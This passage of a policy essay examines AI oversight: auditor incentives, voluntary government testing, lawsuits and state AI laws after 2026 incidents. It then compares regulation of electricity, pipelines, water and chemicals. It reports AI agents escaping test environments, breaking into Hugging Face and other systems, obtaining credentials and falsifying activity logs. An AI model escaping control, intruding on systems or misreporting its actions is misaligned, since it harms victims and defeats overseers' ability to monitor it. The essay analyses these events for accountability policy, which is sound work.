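- **A committee of independent board members.** It receives reports from everyone involved, including the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

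This structure is sensible and covers more than the government's hacking test. How well it works depends on whether the layers fail independently. If the controls, the review team and the auditor would each miss a certain fault 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if all three rely on the same connection log, and the log leaves out one type of connection, all three would miss a break-in that used it. The auditor must therefore be able to collect its own evidence instead of just reading the company's.

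The auditor also needs a standard for judging whether the controls are adequate. If an auditor checks only that controls work as the company intended, a company with weak controls will pass as long as they work as designed. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may eventually solve this problem, though they will be writing the standards for their own audits.

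Mascellino mentions no rule in the accord about who chooses or pays the auditor. Presumably each company will hire and pay its own. The findings go to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to show them to the government, customers or the public. That is a weakness where a company could do great harm to outsiders, because board members are there to look after the company.

An auditor who depends on the company for work also has a reason to be lenient. Suppose the auditor makes $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for ten years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $4 million (0.2 × $20 million). If a lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a scandal that would cost the auditor $30 million, its expected cost is only $1.5 million, which makes it the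 cheaper report. If somebody else assigns the auditors and pays them from a common fund, the expected $4 million loss disappears and the honest report becomes cheaper than the lenient one.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a change of this kind on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than a developer's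 safety controls, and the factories faced a regulator that could punish them. The experiment is still good evidence that the details missing from the accord matter a lot.

The six companies could adopt most of this without legislation. They could pay into a shared fund, let an outside body assign the auditors, and publish a summary of each report. Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, so they will soon need auditors anyway.

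### Checks that a company can refuse

The best argument for voluntary access is that it already exists. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and officials completed the framework about two months after the June order. Congress hadn't passed a law requiring any of this. A draft bill of more than 250 pages would require outside audits, but EY's *Executive order on “Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security”* (2026) considered sweeping federal regulation unlikely in 2026. Without voluntary testing, the government probably wouldn't have tested the models that developers released that summer.

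Confidentiality may also lead companies to share more. Under the order, the government can raise concerns privately, so a developer can reveal a weakness without telling its rivals or anyone who might exploit it. A company that expected the government to publish every weakness might remove anything embarrassing before submitting a model, or not submit it at all. But the British institute publishes results and still gets access to leading models, so companies will evidently accept some publicity.

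Some critics would prefer even less government involvement. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that standards should come from practitioners' experience, because government licensing tends to become a barrier that protects established companies. This argument is somewhat persuasive against the current framework, which only a few large companies have seen.

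The main weakness of a voluntary check is that the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse it. Suppose government testers catch 80 per cent of the dangerous models they examine, and ten dangerous models are about to be released. If every developer takes part, the testers catch eight. If the developers of five of those models suspect a problem and refuse testing, the testers catch only four.

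Publicity could reduce this problem. If customers knew which developers had declined a review, they might reasonably assume the worst, and a developer with a safe model would take part to avoid that suspicion. But the government hasn't published a list of participants, so a utility may be unable to tell a developer that declined from one that passed. A public list of the models that had completed a review would give developers a stronger reason to take part, without revealing any test results.

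A company can also accept the check and ignore the result. The order gives officials no power to delay a model because of what they find in a review. They would have to persuade the developer or use some other law, as they did with Anthropic. The auditor under the accord has even less power, since it can only report to the board. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for industry and isn't hostile to voluntary measures, but its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that a review mainly lets companies and the government exchange information. The paper says accountability also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and some way to judge whether a company did what it promised.

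### Nobody inspects the plant

The government tests a frontier developer's model before release, and the accord's auditor examines the developer's controls. Neither would check the waterworks that lets a model set its chlorine dose, including whether the operator on duty at night can take over within 15 minutes. The dosing software is probably a small predictive model from an industrial supplier rather than a frontier model, in which case neither the tests nor the audit would cover it.

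The June order tells agencies to make defensive tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and it sets up a clearinghouse, now called GOLD EAGLE, to find and fix flaws in software. Operators take part voluntarily. GOLD EAGLE might find a flaw in the pump controller before an attacker does, but the utility would still have to install the fix, keep its old controller working and practise using it.

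## What follows when an AI company causes harm or breaks a promise

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers while the companies were testing them, and no outside check stopped the intrusions. As of early December, no public authority appears to have fined any of the four companies over the intrusions or won a court order against one. California has gone furthest by suing OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that long predate the company.

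### What the models reached, and how the public found out

| Developer | What its models reached | How the public found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face's servers; RubyGems, a library of shared code; Australian government websites; a German website | OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July; the others came out later | An outside investigation, a subpoena and lawsuits |
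| Anthropic | Outside systems in four incidents, including a public software repository | Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September | Anthropic published its own assessment |
| Meta | Another company's systems | Meta confirmed it in August | No known penalty |
| Google | Three companies' systems | Google confirmed it in September | No known penalty |

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best documented. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part and obtained confidential information, including working credentials, according to the complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The attack began around 10 July and OpenAI announced it within about 11 days, but OpenAI had learned of it from Hugging Face. The public waited much longer to hear about intrusions in May. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed the one involving the German website,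 according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A company has less to gain from silence when the victim already knows, so prompt disclosure in such a case is weak evidence that the company will disclose other incidents.

OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report is still the best outside account of what the agents did, but it can't settle whether OpenAI was careless, which is what a court would most want to know.

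Anthropic described its own four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers reported a separate incident. The Commerce Department suspended two Claude models in June, about seven weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure, so the suspension wasn't a punishment for anything the disclosures revealed.

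CNN reported the Meta intrusion in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

### Suing under laws that don't mention AI

Laws against computer misuse punish people who enter a system without permission. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, a New York nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. LASST is suing on its own behalf, although Duball calls the case a class action. It wants a court to forbid OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages,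 according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously, because a California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from making that argument since January 2026. But LASST must still show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone else to. LASST's best evidence is probably what OpenAI knew beforehand. It alleges that the company took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, shortly before the attack.

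LASST also has to show that it suffered a loss itself, and it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. Hugging Face would have a much simpler claim but hasn't sued. LASST's founder told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this. He may mean that a company that works with the large developers is reluctant to sue one. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no court appears to have ruled on it.

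In a negligence suit, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused a loss. A public promise can help the victim by showing which precautions the company itself considered reasonable. People have brought such claims mainly over chatbots. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that seven suits filed in California in November 2025 included wrongful death claims and alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence under the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow argues the amendment doesn't apply.

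Negligence law can leave businesses uncompensated when an infrastructure failure costs them only money. A huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove residents out, and local businesses lost their customers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that these businesses couldn't sue in negligence for purely financial losses. If faulty dosing software closed a town's water supply for a week and hurt nobody, the restaurants that had to shut might likewise get nothing.

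Even partial liability could change a company's decision, though. In the earlier example, a $2 million shut-off cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points, and a disaster cost the utility $50 million and everybody else $450 million. Suppose the others can sue for only $150 million, because the remaining $300 million is lost trade that they can't recover. The shut-off would then pay for itself if the utility expected at least one in three of these suits to succeed, because 0.02 × ($50 million + $150 million ÷ 3) = $2 million. Suits could succeed that often, but a utility whose lawyers were confident of winning would still leave the shut-off out.

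### California and Florida go to court

The laws that apply most directly to broken promises are those against deception. A regulator generally has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. A claim like "We test our models in a sealed environment under constant monitoring" is specific enough for a court to compare with the facts, while "We take safety seriously" is usually too vague to count.

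California's suit, filed on 16 November, does roughly that. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to Bonta, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He doesn't claim that all of these cases involved a break-in.

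Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure and the public at risk, and so are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. This claim doesn't depend on any promise, so it could protect a waterworks whose staff had never read OpenAI's safety page. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

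OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. The complaint about consistency is fair, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had intrusions too, but it is a weak defence. OpenAI also cites the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Attorney General James Uthmeier accused them of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Much of the case depends on specific assurances. PPC Land, an advertising news site, cites LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections".

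The case spent part of the summer in federal court until a judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

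If Uthmeier wins, a state trial judge will have to decide which guardrails a frontier model needs and who is independent enough to assess them. The judge could appoint experts, but the process would still amount to licensing one company without published criteria, and its competitors could continue as before.

State attorneys general can also bargain with companies. OpenAI needed to satisfy Bonta's office before it could restructure in 2025, and he used the negotiations to secure concessions that "safety will be prioritized", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A little over a year later, he was suing the company for putting growth ahead of safety. The concession's general wording evidently left room for disagreement over what it required.

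### What AI laws require of developers

Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier developers. The EU has binding rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from its delayed duties for AI used in infrastructure. The table leaves out Illinois, whose SB 315 resembles the laws of California and New York.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
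| Main threshold | Over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | A model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
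| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 sets penalties and requires companies to report regularly to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's deadline and threshold, and reports that the state has opened registration for developers. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its audit requirement, which starts a year later, will be the first in any state law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

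The American fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.002 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $1.5 billion. Even if detection were certain, a single $1 million fine would be less than the cost of a $2 million safeguard. However, a developer that failed to report 80 incidents might face 80 penalties.

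SB 53's most useful feature may be that it makes a company's promises legally binding. A large developer chooses most of what goes into its framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it must publish the framework, follow it, and not make materially false statements about whether it does. In February 2026, Anthropic could still drop its commitment to pause because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

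The first public dispute over this duty came within weeks. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disagreed and said the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous, Fortune (2026) reported. Salesforce and researchers had a similar disagreement over whether the company's bug bounty kept a White House commitment, but in this case California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court to settle the question. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 has become public.

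### The incident that nobody had to report

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the governor's emergency office, which receives the reports, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". The law requires companies to report a short list of events, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent entered a pumping station's controls and left without changing anything, the company probably wouldn't have to report that either.

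SB 53 also requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The requirement excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior". METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, but OpenAI was testing their hacking rather than their honesty. A lawyer could therefore argue that the requirement did apply, though the state evidently disagreed.

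Even if a report had been required, the public wouldn't necessarily have seen it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to California Legislature records. The exemption is reasonable when a report describes a flaw that others could exploit, but a utility wouldn't learn from the state that a model it used had been involved in an incident.

New York's shorter deadline won't help with an event that its law doesn't count as an incident. The EU's definition is more useful for infrastructure because it includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code accompanying the EU's AI Act gives developers two days to first report such a disruption. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it in 2025 but still has to meet its legal duties in some other way. But the Act largely excludes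 research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models, so it isn't clear that the Act would have covered an identical attack on a European company.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress when he told Mission Local this, and had an obvious interest in being right. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. The first audits would have been due in 2026, so an auditor might not have looked at OpenAI's testing before the agents escaped. A shutdown requirement wouldn't have helped much until somebody noticed the escape.

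The emergency office defends the narrower law by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That's reasonable, because reports of every stolen password could make the important ones hard to find. But a law on loss of control is probably too narrow if it doesn't cover hundreds of agents attacking another company for two and a half days. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for a stronger SB 53, and Newsom's office says the state designed SB 53 to be updated.

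### Federal proposals

Two Democratic senators have proposed federal measures, but none has become law. Mark Warner introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024 with Republican Thom Tillis. It would have extended the government's databases of software flaws to cover AI and created a database of AI incidents that companies reported voluntarily. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

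Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles on 7 October 2026. She wants NIST to write enforceable standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors to confirm that a model meets them before release, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Her list of dangers includes agents that escape secure testing environments. An audit just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion, but she also proposes standards for development and continuous testing.

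Cantwell's framework describes what legislation should contain, and as a member of the minority she can't schedule a committee vote on it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technology had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's earlier proposals and that consensus was "elusive", Duball reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, like any other bill, will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

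### How much force existing law gives a promise

Companies that prefer voluntary commitments can argue that these already have legal force, because a company that breaks a public promise can be sued for deception. Trump made a similar argument when he announced the accord. If people misuse frontier models, he said, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He did not mention the FTC, the federal agency most likely to bring a deception suit.

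This argument has considerable merit. California Attorney General Bonta has advised AI companies that existing state law applies to them. He sued OpenAI less than four months after it announced the Hugging Face intrusion, while the state's AI safety law didn't require a report. General laws apply regardless of a company's revenue or how much computation it used to train a model. Their penalties can also be larger. California can seek up to $2,500 for each act of unfair competition, and courts may count every misleading communication separately. In 2022, an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

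Companies take the risk of being sued seriously. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. But unpredictable claims give engineers little guidance. A company that fears being sued might strengthen its test environment, or it might have lawyers rewrite its website.

If prosecutors pursue broken promises vigorously and no law requires any promise, companies may make fewer promises or vaguer ones. That would be rational, because deception law can enforce only the promises a company makes. A company that promises to seal its test environment takes a legal risk that a more evasive competitor avoids. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring a published framework, although a company can still choose modest commitments. Deception law and publication requirements therefore work better together than either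 would alone.

Enforcement also depends on what officials can find out. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. If Bonta is right, even an official with legal power to demand documents has struggled to learn what happened, and a customer would have far less chance of learning why the company broke a promise.

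Lawsuits are slow, too. Facebook paid no fine when it settled with the FTC over broken privacy promises in 2012. It paid $5 billion in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement. Nuisance cases can take even longer. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, other California cities and counties joined, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Frontier developers replace their models several times a year, so a final judgment in OpenAI's case may concern systems that nobody has used for a decade. Florida's request for a temporary injunction matters partly because a court could grant one much sooner.

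A company also can't lose more than it has. If a small industrial firm with $20 million in assets supplies the software that sets a town's chlorine dose, a disaster that costs outsiders $450 million threatens the firm no more than one that costs them $20 million. OpenAI could pay a very large judgment, but a firm like this probably couldn't, unless the utility had required it to carry insurance before buying the software.

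## What happened in electricity, pipelines, water, chemicals and nuclear power

Courts may take years to decide the AI cases, but older American industries offer evidence on how much difference compulsory rules make. Electricity, pipelines, water and chemicals have switched between voluntary and compulsory rules, or tried to. Chemical and nuclear companies have also set up bodies to regulate themselves.

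Nobody has run a proper experiment, which would make a rule compulsory for a random half of an industry's plants and compare their accidents with the other half's. Governments and companies mostly changed the rules after disasters. Disasters also frighten managers into being careful, so a later improvement could come from the new rule or from the fright. And because disasters are rare, the decade after one would usually pass without another even if the rules had stayed the same.

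### Electricity: fines for breaking the industry's own standards

In the 1960s American power companies ran the grid under voluntary guides. A blackout in November 1965 cut power to 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and a bill on reliability followed in 1967, according to NERC, the body that writes the grid's standards. The bill didn't pass, and in 1968 the utilities set up NERC themselves.

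On 14 August 2003 another blackout cut power to more than 50 million customers in Ontario, the Northeast and the Midwest, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. US and Canadian investigators traced it to Ohio, where power lines had sagged into overgrown trees and a control room's alarm software had failed without the operators realising. They also found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards.

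Congress made reliability standards compulsory in 2005 and gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the power to approve and enforce them. When FERC (2007) ended the voluntary regime, it acknowledged that some people thought the regime had been good enough, but said that the blackout had changed how regulators saw the interconnected grid. FERC noted that NERC had itself campaigned for enforceable standards, which makes sense because a utility that trims its trees can still lose power if a neighbouring utility doesn't trim its own.

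The new rules were mostly the old ones with penalties attached. FERC made 83 of NERC's standards compulsory, although it thought 56 of them needed significant improvement, and put off a decision on another 24 until it had more information (FERC order, July 2007). It approved the first compulsory cybersecurity standards in January 2008. Some utilities still broke the rules, but they were now caught and fined. In 2019, for example, NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards.

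It is much harder to say whether the grid became more reliable as a result. In 2017, nearly ten years after the standards became compulsory, the trade publication Power Magazine was still asking whether their benefits justified the cost of compliance. The standards didn't prevent a failure in September 2011 that cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in the Southwest. The absence of a bigger failure would be only weak evidence that the standards work. The blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were 38 years apart, and if failures on that scale happen about that often, there is a 60 per cent chance of going 19 years without one even if the standards achieve nothing.

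The electricity case is therefore good evidence that a regulator can make voluntary standards enforceable before their wording is perfect, but only weak evidence that doing so prevents blackouts.

### Pipelines: three weeks from attack to order

Congress gave the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) power over pipeline security about two decades before the agency used it to require cybersecurity measures. For most of that time TSA relied on voluntary guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*. In December 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found significant weaknesses in how TSA managed its pipeline security programme. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) also describes operators choosing among a range of guidelines and standards.

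In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial then disconnected some of the systems that controlled the pipeline, and much of the East Coast's fuel supply stopped for several days. The company's chief executive told the Senate that the attackers got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. A second login step would have cost very little, so cost was not a good reason to go without one.

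TSA issued its first binding directive within three weeks of the Colonial attack and a second in July. The directives went beyond TSA's earlier guidelines, which GAO said that month had left out key measures for reducing cyber risks. If pipelines became safer afterwards, the improvement might have come from the legal duty, from better instructions, or from executives taking the threat more seriously after the attack.

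The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later reviewed the directives and concluded that they should strengthen operators' defences, but that several critical operators had failed to meet one or more requirements in the second directive, HSToday reported. TSA responded with action plans and warning notices, but it couldn't easily tell which requirements those operators had still not met.

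That is a poor record for a regulator, but we still know more than anyone could have under the voluntary guidelines, when ignoring a guideline didn't count as a failure and TSA therefore had no failures to track. Nobody has shown that successful attacks became rarer. The number of attacks depends heavily on what criminals and foreign governments choose to do, and victims of minor attacks used to have good reason not to disclose them.

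### Water: most of the inspected utilities broke a binding rule

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried something similar for drinking water in March 2023, with much weaker legal authority. It sent the states a memorandum telling them to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them, arguing that EPA was creating a new duty without going through the procedure for making a rule. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October, so the court never decided who was right.

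The memorandum lasted about seven months, too short a time to tell whether the checks would have worked. But the legal basis clearly matters. TSA could act in three weeks because Congress had already given it the power, while EPA had to argue that an old power to inspect waterworks also covered their computers.

Water utilities had cybersecurity duties even without the memorandum. Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act requires every community system that serves more than 3,300 people to assess its risks and revise its emergency plans every five years, as Nextgov's *More than 70% of surveyed water systems failed to meet EPA cyber standards* (2024) explains. Utilities certify to EPA that they have done this. EPA found that over 70 per cent of the systems it inspected didn't fully comply with the Act. It said some had never changed their default passwords, or had several people sharing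 one login.

This figure is evidence against a compulsory rule that relies on utilities to report on themselves. It doesn't prove that voluntary cybersecurity failed, or that compulsory cybersecurity in general did. Business Law Today's *EPA Warns Water Utilities Against Cyberattacks* reports that the failures were found in inspections since September 2023 and were mostly of basic requirements in a binding law, such as incomplete risk assessments and emergency plans. The figure doesn't show whether the same utilities would have done worse with no rule, because nobody inspected a comparable group without one. The inspected systems also may not be typical, since an agency with few inspectors has reason to start with the utilities it is worried about.

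Incomplete documents are also only a rough measure of danger. One utility could have a complete emergency plan but a pump controller whose password is "1234", while its neighbour has good passwords but a plan that is missing two pages. An inspector who checks only documents would fail the second utility, even though it is safer.

EPA announced it would inspect more water systems and, where appropriate, take civil or criminal action. EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2024) also lists steps utilities should take immediately. Money remains a problem. In August 2025 the agency offered about $9 million in grants to help midsize and large systems become more resilient, which would leave little for each system if many applied.

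### Chemicals: a binding programme disappears

Chemical security went the other way, from compulsory to voluntary. From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) covered sites whose chemicals a terrorist could steal or release. In 2023 CISA classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, from fences to cybersecurity, and CISA aimed to inspect it every two years. If a site broke its plan, CISA could order it to correct the violation.

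The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Axios (2023) reported that the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate before the summer recess. Axios also reported that the chemical industry worried the lapse would put its facilities at risk.

Congress had still not restored the programme when GAO's *Chemical Security* reviewed the consequences in September 2026. Owners now decide for themselves what security they need. CISA can't make them report which chemicals they hold, so it no longer knows where all the high-risk sites are.

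This should have been the best natural experiment in the five industries. A senator's objection, rather than a disaster or a change in the threat, ended the programme, and thousands of sites lost their obligations on the same day. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) found that at least 550 of the roughly 3,300 sites then in the programme also came under other federal programmes, many of whose requirements overlapped with it. Researchers could have used those sites as a comparison group for the ones that lost all federal oversight of their security.

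CISA told GAO that it hadn't assessed the effects of the lapse. GAO asked for the old inspection data, but CISA no longer kept them in a form that GAO could review or rely on. There wasn't a good baseline anyway, as GAO had found in 2018 that the programme's performance measure didn't capture how much its security measures reduced a site's vulnerability.

Four months after the lapse, Kelly Murray, CISA's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the agency had previously carried out about 160 inspections a month, and that more than a third had found security gaps. If CISA had continued at that rate until September 2026, it would have made about 5,900 more inspections and found gaps in some 2,000 of them. Murray also estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals in those four months without CISA's knowledge, according to Industrial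 Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty*.

These estimates come from an agency that wanted its programme back, but the companies told GAO much the same thing. They most missed a service that checked their staff and visitors against the government's list of suspected terrorists. CISA had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. It spent about $500,000 a year on this for around eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. That seems worth the money if even one of the 13 was planning to steal explosives, though being on the list doesn't prove that any of them was.

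Even a conscientious company can't replace this service, because only the government has the list. GAO therefore recommended that CISA set up a voluntary version, but CISA declined. It had told GAO that it didn't know how many companies would sign up, which would make the scheme hard to plan and pay for, and that it would have to protect people's personal details.

CISA's main voluntary alternative is ChemLock, which offers free advice, training and site assessments. CISA expanded it after the lapse and then cut it back. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and most on-site assessments have stopped. In January Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, quoted budget plans that would eliminate ChemLock. CISA was still planning for it in June, when it expected about 450 requests for services a year, according to PolicyRisk's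 *Homeland Security Wants Feedback on New ChemLock Forms* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a count of actual participants. If each request came from a different site, a year's requests would cover 1 per cent of the country's chemical facilities, or 14 per cent of the old high-risk list if all the sites were on it.

The government removed the companies' duty to comply and then most of the help they received, so the lapse doesn't show how a well-run voluntary programme would have performed. The lapse does weaken one argument against compulsion, that companies stop talking to a regulator who can punish them. Company representatives told GAO that before the lapse they discussed their weaknesses candidly with CISA's experts, without fear of penalties. They trusted CISA less after it lost its powers, because the people they knew had left.

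### Responsible Care: fewer accidents, more pollution

The chemical industry also regulates itself. After the Bhopal disaster, polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry, and favourable opinions of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

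The codes required companies to set up programmes but did not specify the results they had to achieve. A member had to have a programme for continually reducing waste, for example, but could choose its own target, and using less office paper could count. Members assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a company on those grounds.

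Several groups of economists and management researchers have tested whether this worked. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) compared members' toxic pollution with that of other chemical companies. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) made the same comparison with more years of data, and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) looked at accidents. From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested the effect of certification on pollution, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested its effect on accidents.

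| Study | Data | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Pollution | Members improved no faster than others, and perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Pollution | 15.9 per cent higher at members' plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Serious accidents | 2.99 fewer a year per 100 members' plants, or 0.66 fewer by another method |
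| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Pollution after certification | No detectable change |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | No detectable change |

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. The companies that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than average. After 1990, non-members' yearly reduction in pollution sped up by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. But when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap in members' progress relative to their sectors was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this stricter test relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. It is therefore safer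 to conclude that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

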